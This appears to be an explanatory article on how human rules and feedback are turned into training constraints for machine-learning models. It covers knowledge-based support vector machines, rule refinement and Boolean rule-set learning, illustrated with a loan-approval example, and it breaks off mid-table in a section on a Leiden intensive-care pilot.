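# Human feedback as constraints in machine learning: how users' rules enter training, and when revising them helps

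## Rules, constraints and training: the basic ideas

In machine learning, a constraint is a requirement a model must meet in addition to fitting its training data. Many constraints start as knowledge people already have. For example, a credit officer knows which applicants the bank's policy accepts and can state part of that knowledge as a rule, such as "if an applicant meets these conditions, approve the loan." There are methods for including such rules in the training of many kinds of model, from support vector machines, an older type of classifier, to language models. These methods differ mainly in how strictly they enforce a rule and whether someone has to write it down first.

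### Training on data, and where data mislead

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which textbooks write together as θ. Each training example pairs an input x, such as an applicant's age, income and education, with a label y, such as "approved". A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output f(x; θ) lies from the label. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over n examples:

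minimise L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

There are good reasons to trust this procedure on average, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow any particular rule. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, recall the classical result that, under mild conditions and with enough examples, the solution on the sample comes close to the solution for the whole population the sample came from. This result covers only the average over that population. Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues (2026), in *CG4AI*, point out that a model can behave correctly on its training data and still produce unsafe outputs on new inputs.

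Suppose a bank approves every applicant who is over 30, earns more than 50,000 and holds a master's degree. It trains a model on its past decisions, and the model also uses many other features. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show how a model can go out of date. The model may now wrongly reject applicants between the two age limits, because it learned from decisions made under the old one. Training it on more decisions from the same years would only reinforce the old limit.

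Rare cases cause a different problem because they barely affect the model's overall error rate. If ten of 100,000 past applicants combine a master's degree with seasonal farm income, getting all ten wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to that rate.

Loan data are also one-sided, because a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, checked the consequences using a rare set of real loans that a lender had approved at random. They warn that testing a scoring model on previously accepted applicants overstates how well it works, since those applicants are the ones an earlier model rated least risky. Guessing the missing outcomes of rejected applicants improved the models only modestly, while correcting the test looked more promising.

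Finally, the world can change after training in two ways, which need different remedies. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) distinguishes a change in the mix of inputs (an X-shift) from a change in the relation between inputs and labels (a Y|X-shift). If the bank opens a branch in a university town and its applicants become younger, that is an X-shift. The move from 30 to 26 is a Y|X-shift because the right answer for the same applicant changes. Y|X-shifts are common in tabular data, often because the table lacks some variable that matters, and old data may then contain little information about the new situation. A person who knows what changed can supply that information.

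### Rules, coverage and conflict

A rule, in the sense used from here on, is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this output should follow". Each condition names a feature, a comparison and a value. The bank's new rule has three:

if age > 26 and income > 50,000 and education = master's, then approve

*FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) widens the definition slightly by also allowing the "then" part to be a distribution over outputs, such as "approve with probability 0.8". An expert can use this to express doubt.

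The coverage of a rule is the set of cases that satisfy all its conditions, whatever their labels. The new rule covers a 28-year-old with a master's degree and an income of 60,000. It does not cover a 28-year-old who earns 40,000, so the model decides that case. The rule specifies whom the bank should approve, but it does not imply that the bank should reject everyone else.

A rule set is a group of rules used together, and its coverage is every case that at least one of them covers. Two rules conflict if some possible case meets the conditions of both and they prescribe different outputs. Suppose the bank also has the rule "if the applicant defaulted in the past two years, then reject". Our 28-year-old, with a recent default, falls under both rules. The conflict can go unnoticed for years if no such person applies.

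Alkan and colleagues list three ways to resolve a conflict between two rules. The bank can remove the overlap from both rules, so that the model's decisions on those applicants again depend on the old data. It can write a new rule for the overlap that mixes the two outputs, such as approval with probability one half, though this suits experts' uncertain estimates better than it suits a lending policy. Or it can ask the people who wrote the rules to agree. Editing one rule can also create a new conflict with another, so the bank has to check for conflicts after every change.

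### The constrained problem

With rules numbered k = 1 to m, training under constraints takes this general form:

minimise L(θ) subject to violationₖ(θ) ≤ εₖ for every rule k

The violation measures how much the model's outputs break rule k, and the tolerance εₖ is the highest violation allowed. For the age rule, a natural measure is the share of covered applicants whom the model rejects. A tolerance of 0 then allows no rejections among them, while 0.02 allows up to two in a hundred.

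In the version that Chamon and colleagues study, each constraint has its own loss and its own population, such as a subgroup of applicants. This helps with rare cases: the ten applicants with seasonal income barely affect an average over 100,000, but their own constraint averages over those ten alone. Constraints can also work without labelled examples. Magnouche and colleagues let them apply to inputs that are not in the training data, so the bank could describe a hundred hypothetical 28-year-olds and require the model to approve them.

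Sometimes no parameters meet every limit, because two rules conflict or the model is too simple to satisfy all the rules at once. The problem is then infeasible, and someone has to loosen a tolerance, rewrite a rule or choose a more flexible model.

There are three common treatments of a rule in this problem.

A hard constraint is a rule that the finished model must satisfy exactly, or within a stated tolerance. Engineers can sometimes guarantee this by building the rule into the model. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an alarm that should sound if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake. If the program computes the alarm from its burglary and earthquake predictions, the three outputs cannot contradict the rule, though a missed burglary can still cause a missed alarm.

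A fixed penalty weight turns the rule into a soft constraint, which the model may break, but violations increase the training objective. Training no longer uses the tolerances and minimises L(θ) + w₁·violation₁(θ) + … + wₘ·violationₘ(θ), with weights chosen in advance.

A multiplier is a penalty weight that training adjusts automatically. The weight rises while the violation exceeds the tolerance and falls when the violation is below it.

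The right treatment depends first on the kind of rule. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights suit preferences and that a non-negotiable requirement belongs in the problem as a constraint. Part of their case is that constraints improve accountability. An auditor can check whether a model meets a tolerance of 0.02, and raising the tolerance to 0.05 visibly relaxes the policy. Lowering a weight from 3 to 2 can relax the policy just as much, but it looks like routine tuning because the weight doesn't state a limit that an auditor can check. They also accept that where no clear threshold exists, a constraint draws a sharper line than the problem warrants. The bank's age limit is plainly a requirement, while "Favour applicants with steady employment" is probably a preference.

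None of these treatments guarantees that a model satisfying a constraint on its training data will also satisfy it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues note that penalties have the same weakness. Chamon and colleagues give a small example in which enforcing the constraints strictly leads to a worse model. The better of two candidate models is exactly at the limit of both constraints in the population. In any sample, chance variation almost surely puts it slightly over at least one limit, so training rejects it and selects a model with twice the loss. Loosening the limits slightly would let training keep the better model.

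### Where rules come from and where they enter

The bank might write down its policy before training a model. Training can then take the rules into account from the start, and the main difficulty is reconciling them with the data.

A user can also supply a rule when a model already exists, as with the change from 30 to 26. A feedback rule is one that a user supplies or edits in response to what a model does. Daly and colleagues show the user a rule that explains the model's decision, and the user changes the one condition that is wrong. This is much less work than writing out an entire lending policy. The usual alternatives are slow, because relabelling old decisions takes a lot of work and waiting for new ones leaves the model wrong in the meantime.

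In the remaining situation, nobody has written the rule down. Experienced loan officers may turn down a certain kind of application fairly consistently, though no manual mentions it, and someone has to infer the rule from their choices. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, separate feedback that experts state in general terms from feedback on particular cases. Unwritten rules matter because people find it hard to list everything in advance. Zhang, Pazour and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Human Enrichment and Refinement in Interactive Optimization*, make this point about planning software that improves its plans with a person's help. They distinguish adjusting a value in a known constraint, such as changing 30 to 26, from adding or removing a constraint, such as a new condition on recent defaults. In 21 of the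 28 papers they reviewed, the person only adjusted values, so research in that field has paid far less attention to finding constraints that the model lacks.

Feedback from any source can enter at several points. Chen and colleagues give the example of a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. An engineer can add or remove training examples, add a penalty to the loss, or restrict the search to parameters for which the relation holds. The bank can likewise relabel past applicants aged 27 to 30 in the data, penalise their rejection in the loss, or search only among models that approve them. It can also leave the model alone and change its output, which takes effect at once but keeps the old age limit inside the model. Adding or relabelling examples only encourages the requested behaviour, and the effect of a penalty depends on its weight.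 Restricting the parameters guarantees the behaviour, provided the engineer can find a restriction that expresses the rule.

### Three measures of success

Model-rule agreement is the share of covered cases on which the model's output matches the rule. Outside-coverage accuracy is the share of correct outputs on all other cases from the same population. Accuracy on new populations is measured on people or places that the data did not represent. Claims that rules improve a model often rest on only one of these measures.

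The measures can differ, as a made-up example for the bank shows. The bank has 1,000 held-out applicants, whom it used neither for training nor for revising its rules, with correct labels under the new policy. The new rule covers 100 of them. The old model approves the 60 who are over 30 and rejects the 40 who are aged 27 to 30, so agreement is 60%. On the other 900 applicants, the model is right 810 times, or 90%.

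Now the bank adds many artificial examples of approved 28-year-olds and retrains. The model is simple and learns to lower the age limit for everybody, including people with low incomes or no degree. Agreement rises to 100%. But the new model also approves 72 applicants outside the coverage whom the old model correctly rejected, so accuracy there falls to 738 out of 900, or 82%. Total correct decisions drop from 870 to 838.

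Test data can also make a model look worse than it is. If the labels came from the old policy, the 40 younger applicants would be labeled "rejected", and a model that followed the new rule perfectly would be marked wrong on all 40.

Alkan and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off on public datasets, with 50 runs per setting and three rules in each run. On data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, they imposed the rules on the model's outputs using the strict version of the method of Daly and colleagues. Agreement rose by about 0.20, but outside the rules' coverage, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by about 0.17. On breast cancer data the trade-off was far worse, with agreement rising by between 0.02 and 0.07 and the F1 score outside the coverage falling by around 0.3. The score probably falls outside the coverage because the method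 also flips the output for cases that met the original rule but fail the edited one.

The size of these losses is uncertain because results varied widely from run to run. The "users" were also a program that distorted the model's own rules at random, so a careful expert who changes one age limit should do less harm. The trade-off is not inevitable. When Alkan and colleagues retrained the model on added examples instead, agreement on the mushroom data rose by 0.04 to 0.05 and the outside score hardly moved. But they found that beyond some number of added examples, which depends on the model and the dataset, the loss in overall performance generally outweighs the gain in agreement.

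A model that does well on both agreement and outside-coverage accuracy may still do badly on a new population. A rule with an income threshold of 50,000 may be sensible in one region and far too strict in another, and the model can follow it in both. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cites large losses of accuracy under changed conditions in image and language tasks, and notes that few studies had tested this on tabular data, despite their use in credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The kind of change also seems to matter. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), both XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and the neural network TabPFN v2 were less accurate on datasets where the relation between inputs and labels had changed than on those where only the inputs had. Some of that gap may come from other differences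 between the datasets, since each kind of change was tested on different data.

Technical methods for handling such changes have a mixed record. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of in-hospital death at hospitals outside the training data. The study used eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from many hospitals.

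## Expert rules as linear constraints in support vector machines

The bank's age rule covers infinitely many possible applicants, but a training set contains only a few of them. Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2002), in *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, showed that for a linear support vector machine, a simple type of model, a handful of linear constraints is enough to enforce a rule on everyone the rule covers. The method is old and was tested on small problems, but readers can follow every step from the written rule to the trained model by hand.

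### The linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold b. For a case x with n features, its output is

w'x − b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − b

A positive output means class +1, such as "approve", and a negative one means class −1. The points with output zero form the boundary, which is a straight line with two features and a plane with three.

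A support vector machine aims for more than the right sign. It tries to give every training example of class +1 an output of at least 1, and every example of class −1 an output of at most −1. The gap between these two levels is the margin. It widens as the weights shrink, so training looks for small weights. Because real classes overlap, each example i also has a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the problem for T examples is:

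minimise ‖w‖₁ + λ·(ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) subject to yᵢ(w'xᵢ − b) + ξᵢ ≥ 1 and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and λ sets the penalty for misfit. This is a linear program, which standard software solves to the true optimum.

### From a region to a few constraints

The conditions of a rule mark out a region among all possible cases. Written as linear inequalities and stacked on top of one another, they take the form Dx ≤ d, with one row for each condition. "x ≥ 4", for example, becomes −x ≤ −4. A condition may also combine features, such as "income minus debt is at least 20,000". If the rule prescribes class +1, the classifier has to satisfy

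w'x − b ≥ 1 for every x with Dx ≤ d

An expert rule that covers a region imposes one requirement for each point in it, and so infinitely many. In *Knowledge-Based Linear Programming*, Mangasarian studies such problems in general and shows that, under mild assumptions, they can be solved with an ordinary linear program.

The reduction starts from the fact that only the lowest value of w'x in the region matters. If that value is at least b + 1, every point passes. Finding the lowest value is itself a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value:

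minimum of w'x over all x with Dx ≤ d = maximum of −d'u over all u ≥ 0 with D'u + w = 0

The vector u has one entry for each condition of the rule. The two sides are equal as long as the region contains at least one point and the minimum is finite. So the rule holds throughout the region exactly when some u satisfies

u ≥ 0, D'u + w = 0 and d'u + b + 1 ≤ 0

One half of this needs no theorem. Multiply each condition by its entry of u, which is not negative, and add up the results to get u'Dx ≤ u'd. Since D'u = −w, the left side is −w'x, and therefore w'x ≥ −d'u. The last condition makes −d'u at least b + 1. A single u therefore certifies the rule for the whole region. Duality supplies the other half: if the rule does hold everywhere, such a u exists. (Fung and colleagues use Farkas' theorem, which amounts to the same thing.)

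These conditions are linear in the unknowns w, b and u, so the solver can search for the classifier and the certificate together. A rule with k conditions adds k unknowns, one equation per feature, and one inequality. For a rule that prescribes class −1, the signs of w and b change.

Take the rule "x ≥ 4 implies +1" with a single feature. Here D = −1 and d = −4. The equation gives u = w, so w cannot be negative, and the inequality becomes −4w + b + 1 ≤ 0, or

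4w − b ≥ 1

When w is not negative, the output is lowest at x = 4, so checking that point is enough. The classifier with w = 1 and b = 3 passes because its output there is exactly 1. With b = 3.5, the output is 0.5, which has the right sign but falls short of the margin.

The equation D'u + w = 0 also forces the weight of any feature the rule does not mention to zero, because that feature's column of D contains only zeros. An expert might not intend this. For example, the bank's rule approves a 28-year-old with the right income and degree, whatever their debts. If debts could be arbitrarily large, any nonzero weight on debt would reverse the decision for somebody. Adding realistic limits on debt to the rule's conditions allows the weight to be nonzero.

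### Rules as soft constraints

Sometimes no straight boundary satisfies every rule, so Fung and colleagues give the rules slack as well. The equation D'u + w = 0 may miss by an amount η for each feature, and the inequality becomes d'u + b + 1 ≤ ζ. Training then minimises

model complexity + λ · data misfit + µ · advice misfit

where advice misfit is the sum of all η and ζ. ("Advice" is this literature's word for rules.) In the terms used earlier, µ is a penalty weight and the rules are soft constraints. The violation is not a count of the covered cases that the model gets wrong. In the example with x ≥ 4 and η = 0, a ζ of 0.5 lets the output at 4 fall to 0.5, and every covered case still comes out as +1. A ζ of 3 lets it fall to −2.

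Setting µ to zero gives back the ordinary support vector machine. Setting λ to zero trains a classifier on rules alone, and Fung and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 110 breast cancer patients. They used two of the rules by which doctors predict whether the disease will return:

- if at least five lymph nodes are affected and the tumour measures at least 4 cm, then it recurs
- if no nodes are affected and the tumour measures at most 1.9 cm, then it does not recur

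The rules cover only 32 of the 110 patients and classify 22 of those 32 (69%) correctly. Fung and colleagues report an accuracy of 20% for the rules because they count all 78 uncovered patients as errors. The classifier trained from these rules was right for 66.4% of all patients, while a standard support vector machine trained on patient data reached 66.2%.

Two narrow rules can produce a classifier that covers every patient. With unscaled features and no slack, the smallest weights that satisfy both rules are 0.4 for the number of nodes and 0 for tumour size, with b = 1. This classifier predicts recurrence for patients with three or more affected nodes. Neither rule covers a patient with three nodes, so the preference for small weights determines that prediction. The classifier in the experiment may have been different, since scaling and slack both change the solution. Adding the patient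 data brought no noticeable improvement. The rules substituted for data here, but the accuracy was modest for a yes-or-no question.

The other test was closer to the usual situation, in which rules supplement data. The task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede a gene, among 106 sequences. Biologists' 14 rules became 64 regions. None of the sequences met the conditions of any rule, so the rules alone could not have classified any of them, but a region that contains no data can still shift the boundary. Fung and colleagues tested each sequence on a classifier trained on the other 105, and counted 5 errors with the rules and 9 without. A plain neural network made 8 errors and a decision tree 19. KBANN, an earlier method that builds a neural network from the rules and then trains it, made 4.

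The drop from 9 errors to 5 is a 44% reduction, but the difference is only four sequences. Even if the rules corrected four errors and caused no new ones, a difference that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

### When the rule is wrong

*Refining Rules Incorporated into Knowledge-Based Support Vector Learners Via Successive Linear Programming* (Maclin, Wild and colleagues, 2007) tested the effect of a bad rule on artificial cases. Each case had ten features between 0 and 1, but only f₁ and f₂ mattered. A case was positive if 3f₁ − 4f₂ + 0.5 > 0. The good rule stated this condition correctly, while the bad rule replaced the 0 on the right with −1. If the values are spread evenly, half of all cases are positive, but the bad rule labels 74% as positive.

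With the good rule, the classifier made significantly fewer errors than one without rules at every training size from 10 to 200. With the bad rule, it did only as well as one without rules when the available penalty weights included zero, which allowed training to drop the rule. When every available weight was positive, it did worse than one without rules, significantly so from 100 examples on. Slack can therefore limit the damage of a bad rule, but any correct information in the rule is lost as well.

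Maclin and colleagues also trained a support vector machine with no rule, using only the features f₁ and f₂. The classifiers trained with the good rule were not significantly better than this one. Much of the rule's value may therefore have come from singling out these two features. This is consistent with the equation D'u + w = 0, which pushes the weights of features the rule doesn't mention towards zero.

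### Letting the optimiser correct the rule

The bad rule used the right features in the right proportions, and only its threshold was wrong. Maclin and colleagues let training adjust the threshold by replacing the region Dx ≤ d with Dx ≤ d − δ, where δ is a new unknown. They also penalized the size of δ, so the rule changes only if the change lowers the rest of the training objective by more than the penalty.

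This makes the problem harder. In the one-feature example, an adjustable rule "x ≥ 4 + δ implies +1" turns 4w − b ≥ 1 into

4w + δ·w − b ≥ 1

The constraint is now bilinear because it multiplies two unknowns, w and δ. It is linear in either one if the other is fixed, but not in both together. A linear program can't express it, because the average of two valid solutions may be invalid. For example, a threshold of 4 with w = 0 and b = −1 satisfies the constraint, and so does a threshold of 6 with w = 2 and b = 11. Their average, a threshold of 5 with w = 1 and b = 5, violates it because the output at the threshold is 0 instead of 1.

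Successive linear programming gets round this by taking turns:

1. Start with the rule as the expert wrote it, so δ = 0.
2. Hold δ fixed and solve the linear program for the classifier and the certificates u.
3. Hold u fixed and solve a second linear program for δ, together with a new w and b.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until δ hardly changes.

The objective never increases from one step to the next and can't fall below zero, so it converges, though possibly to a local minimum. The method fails if the corrections leave a region empty.

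On the artificial data, the refining method started with the bad rule but soon did as well as the methods that had the good rule. The average δ came close to 1, the error that Maclin and colleagues had put in.

The promoter data gave a less tidy picture. Maclin and colleagues merged the biologists' rules into one, which counts matching DNA letters at 7 positions in one part of the sequence and at 8 positions in another. Thresholds of 5 and 4 came close to the original rules. For the poor version they lowered both to 2. In DNA with random letters, the first version would match about 0.4% of sequences and the poor one nearly half. One kind of correction looked like this:

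- before: if at least 2 of the 7 letters match and at least 2 of the 8 match, then promoter
- after: if at least 5 or 6 of the 7 letters match and at least 2 of the 8 match, then promoter

In other runs the optimiser raised only the second threshold, to 6 or 7, and in about 60% of cases it raised both. The refined classifier had the lowest average error, but it was not significantly better than the classifiers that used the original rule. Very different versions of the rule therefore worked about equally well, which gives a biologist little reason to treat any one of them as a discovery about promoters.

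Moving thresholds is also a limited correction. Suppose an expert's rule is "if x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, then +1", but the true boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 2. Raising both thresholds to 1 makes the rule correct, but it no longer covers the point (0, 3), which the expert had classified correctly. Tilting an edge of the region is a better correction. *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs* (Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik, 2011) made this possible by adjusting D as well as d, so the region becomes (D − F)x ≤ d − f. Training can then remove the part of a region that lies on the wrong side of the boundary, or extend a region that was too small.

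The products of unknowns now include F'u as well as f'u. Kunapuli and colleagues solved the problem by taking turns as before, and also by a second method, the concave-convex procedure, which updates the rules and the certificates together. It uses the identity

r·s = ¼(r + s)² − ¼(r − s)²

For r = 3 and s = 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. Each square is a convex function, which solvers handle well, but their difference is not convex. In each constraint, the procedure keeps the square that leaves the constraint convex and replaces the other with its tangent at the current solution. The tangent never lies above the curve, so any solution that satisfies the approximate constraint also satisfies the true one. The procedure solves this approximate problem, draws new tangents at the solution and repeats. It too finds a local optimum.

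One of the tests used a standard dataset of 768 Pima women, in which the task is to predict diabetes within five years. There were six rules, among them:

- if glucose is at least 140, then diabetes
- if the score for family history is at most 0.5 and age is at most 31, then no diabetes

These two rules conflict for a 25-year-old with high glucose and no family history, so without slack the problem would be infeasible. Unrefined rules helped with few training examples, such as 30, but their effect faded as the number rose towards 100. The refining methods did much better with few examples and also ended at a lower error. On a task from the strategy game Wargus, where players had supplied rules such as "if there are at least five archers, then the tower falls", both new methods again beat fixed rules and threshold-only refinement.

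*Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machines*, a workshop version by Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik (2011), uses ten handwritten-digit tasks of the form "is this a 7 or not?", each with 100 labelled examples. The researchers based the rules on digits they had drawn themselves and blurred together. For most digits, at least one of the two methods had a lower test error than both the standard support vector machine and the one with fixed rules. Both methods improved on threshold-only refinement for every digit.

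All these tests share the assumption that the rule is wrong wherever it disagrees with the data, which is not always true. The assumption held for the artificial rule by construction, and it is plausible for rough advice about a game. It is false for the bank that has just lowered its age limit, where an optimiser using the old decisions would tend to push the threshold back towards 30. The penalty on changes limits this effect, but it applies in the same way whether the rule is careless or reflects a new policy.

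### Using rules while data arrive one by one

The methods so far need the whole dataset at once. In 2010 Kunapuli, Bennett and colleagues, in *Online Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machines*, published a version for data that arrive one example at a time. It builds on a scheme that leaves the classifier alone if it handles the new example with enough margin and otherwise changes it as little as necessary. With m rules, the changed weights are

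new w = ν·(w + α·y·x) + (1 − ν)·r, where ν = 1/(1 + mµ)

The first bracket is the usual correction from the example x with label y, and α grows with the size of the mistake. The rules enter through the vector r, which is the average of each rule's estimate of the right weights. For a rule that prescribes +1, this estimate is −D'u, which follows from the equation D'u + w = 0. With two rules and µ = 0.5, ν is one half, so data and rules count equally in every update. The algorithm then adjusts each u to the new w, but the rules do not change.

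*Online Learning with Knowledge–Based Support Vector Machines*, a poster by Kunapuli, Bennett and colleagues on an earlier version of the method, shows how much depends on µ. On artificial data, learning with very small values was as slow as with no rules. Large values sped up learning but produced a worse classifier, because the rules outweighed the data. A value of 0.001 worked best, but a user could not have known that beforehand.

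The main practical test assigned tuberculosis samples to six genetic lineages, using rules from an expert at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers trained on 50 random samples out of about 38,000 and averaged the results over 200 runs. The algorithm learned faster with the rules, and for two lineages it needed almost no examples. It took under 5 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 for the version that solves the whole problem at once, and in most cases its accuracy soon came close to that version's.

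Rules were probably most valuable for the rarest lineage, *M. africanum*, which had only 154 samples in the whole collection. A random draw of 50 would usually contain none. The known rule for this lineage was too broad, and adding rules about what is not *M. africanum* improved the results significantly. However, overall accuracy is not very informative for such a rare group, because a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 99.6% of the time.

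### What later methods kept

The exact certificate is largely limited to linear models, because its derivation needs an output that is linear in x. Kernels, functions that let a support vector machine draw curved boundaries, already break this condition. Putting a kernel directly into the requirement produces a problem in x to which the duality argument no longer applies. Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2003), in *Knowledge-Based Nonlinear Kernel Classifiers*, therefore derived the linear constraints first and inserted the kernel afterwards. The resulting condition is related to the original one but no longer gives a guarantee for the original region. It can still improve accuracy. On an artificial checkerboard of 16 squares with one training point in each, adding rules about just two of the squares raised accuracy from 89.66% to 98.5%.

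Later methods kept the idea that a rule can constrain a model where there are no labelled examples. Magnouche and colleagues apply constraints to inputs outside the training data, but they check chosen points, whereas Fung and colleagues covered a whole region. The penalty weight µ also has direct successors in the loss functions of neural networks. *Simpler Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machines* (Le, Smola and Gärtner, 2006) changes the set of models that training can choose from instead of adding constraints to the optimisation, an approach that later work also uses.

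The idea of correcting a rule and showing its author the change also lasted, though in this early work the corrections came from the data. In *Integrating Knowledge Capture and Supervised Learning through a Human-Computer Interface*, Walker, Kunapuli and colleagues described a cycle in which a person explains individual Wargus battles, sees where the trained model fails and revises the advice. They built the interface for giving advice but did not study the revision step.

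## Learning a rule set that respects the user's rules

When a model is a short list of rules, a person can read each rule and decide whether to keep or remove it. The algorithm can then search for the other rules while keeping those decisions fixed. In contrast, training a support vector machine with an expert's rules produces weights in which the expert can't find those rules.

### Selecting rules with an integer program

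*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) treats learning as selecting rules from all possible rules. For the bank, each rule would describe a group of applicants to approve. The model approves anyone who satisfies at least one selected rule and rejects everyone else.

Each possible rule k has a variable wₖ, which is 1 if the rule set includes the rule and 0 if not. Its complexity cₖ is one plus its number of conditions, so the bank's age rule has complexity 4. For training example i, let sᵢ be the number of selected rules that the example satisfies. The program is:

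minimise (sum of ξᵢ over positive examples) + (sum of sᵢ over negative examples)

subject to ξᵢ + sᵢ ≥ 1 for every positive example, and c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … ≤ C

The first constraint forces ξᵢ to 1 when no selected rule covers a positive example, so each wrongly rejected applicant counts as one error. A wrongly approved applicant counts once for every selected rule they satisfy, because rejecting them would require removing all of those rules. The budget C keeps the rule set short. With C = 12, there is room for three rules the same length as the age rule.

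The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 50 yes-or-no conditions there are more than 10¹⁵ possible rules, far too many to list. Column generation avoids listing them:

1. Start with a few rules and solve the program with fractional values of w allowed, which makes it a linear program.
2. Read off the dual values. These give a price µᵢ for each positive example, roughly the error that covering it would save, and a price λ for each unit of complexity.
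3. Search for the missing rule with the lowest value of (negative examples covered) − (sum of µᵢ over positive examples covered) + λ·c.
4. If that value is below zero, add the rule and return to step 1. Otherwise stop, and choose among the collected rules with w restricted to 0 and 1.

Suppose a candidate with three conditions covers two rejected applicants and 12 approved ones. Each approved applicant has a price of 0.5, and λ is also 0.5. The candidate's value is 2 − 6 + 2 = −2, so it joins the collection. The search in step 3 is a smaller integer program, in which a variable zⱼ is 1 if the new rule contains condition j.

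On small datasets, this procedure can prove that a rule set is the best possible for the training data. On larger ones, Dash and colleagues used time limits and random samples, which meant giving up that guarantee. Across 15 public datasets, their method's accuracy was never more than one percentage point below that of RIPPER, an established rule learner, and its rule sets were sometimes much simpler. On a bank's marketing data, both methods were about 90% accurate, but the average complexity of their rule sets was 10 for the new method and 56 for RIPPER.

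### Turning feedback into constraints

Dash and colleagues did not include user feedback. The constraints below are an extension that follows from their formulation, not something they tested.

| Feedback | Selecting rules | Generating rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keep this rule | wₖ = 1 | no change |
| Never use this rule | wₖ = 0 | forbid its combination of conditions |
| Never use this variable | wₖ = 0 for every rule that contains it | zⱼ = 0 for every condition on it |

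A kept rule uses up part of the budget. If the bank insists on the age rule and C is 12, the other rules must share the remaining 8. Because the age rule's variable is fixed, old decisions can't overturn it as they can the adjustable rules of Maclin and colleagues.

Forbidding a rule requires a change to the generator as well, or step 3 may keep proposing it. For a rule with conditions 1, 2 and 3, the constraint z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≤ 2 excludes the rule and every longer rule with the same three conditions, but not close copies, such as the same rule with an age limit of 27.

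Barring a variable is broader because it rules out every condition that uses the variable. Dash and colleagues turn each numerical variable into conditions by cutting it at its deciles, the values that divide the data into ten equal parts. Barring age would therefore set as many as 18 of the z variables to zero, one for each cut point and direction. Cutting at deciles can also block a user's own rule, since "age > 26" is unavailable unless 26 is a decile or someone adds it as a cut point.

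A rule that prescribes rejection has to be handled differently, because the set contains only approval rules. To enforce "if the applicant defaulted in the past two years, then reject", the bank can require every approval rule to include the condition "no default in the past two years".

In *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023) added another kind of constraint to this program, which limits the differences in error rates between social groups. They reported a modest loss of accuracy.

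### Systems that accept and reject rules

Two systems from 2018 let users keep and forbid rules, though both search heuristically instead of solving an integer program. Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Anytime Rule Mining System to Ease Iterative Feedback*, built one for a software company that wanted to know which parts of a code change its reviewers could skip. The data contained 730,674 records and 70,900 remarks from reviewers.

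While the program searches, the expert looks at the best rule sets found so far. If the expert accepts a rule, the program adds it to all of these sets, evaluates them again and includes the rule in every later set. The expert can also reject a single rule, a combination of conditions, a variable, or a comparison that points the wrong way. A bank could use the last option to forbid any rule that approves people because their income is *below* some level. The program keeps rejected rules so the expert can undo a decision. Baum and colleagues report that the company application was successful, but they do not measure how much the feedback contributed.

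Sikora, Wróbel and Gudyś (2018), in *GuideR*, measured the effect of such requirements. They used records of 2,584 shifts in coal mines, 170 of which came just before a strong seismic shock. Their score is the geometric mean of two shares: the dangerous shifts that the model correctly recognises and the safe shifts that it correctly recognises. They set the requirements themselves, partly from knowledge of the field.

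| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.708 |
| Use the pulse count from the most active underground sensor at least once for each outcome | 0.711 |
| Include one of three hazard ratings in every rule | 0.580 |
| Bar four variables from the geophones, one of two sensor systems | 0.701 |
| Bar the variables from the seismometers, the other system | 0.622 |

The losses in the third and fifth rows were statistically significant. Requiring a hazard rating in every rule caused the largest loss, even though experts had developed the rating methods. Banning the four geophone variables caused almost no loss, perhaps because two energy readings from the same geophones were still allowed. Banning a variable can have little effect when another variable carries the same information.

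Feedback on rules also can't affect the cases that no rule covers. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, found that RIPPER's rules covered only 31% of test cases on average, and the rest got a default answer. Their method maximises coverage within limits that the user sets on each rule's accuracy and length, and on the number of rules and their overlap.

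### The Leiden intensive-care pilot

*Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* (Yang, 2024) reports a small pilot at Leiden University Medical Center in which a physician's objections changed a model. The model predicted which patients would return to intensive care within seven days of moving to an ordinary ward. The data from 2020 had 550 variables and covered 9,737 training patients and 2,435 test patients, about 7% of whom were readmitted.

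The algorithm learned five rules. Each gives a probability of readmission, estimated from the training patients it covers:

| | Conditions | Readmitted | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
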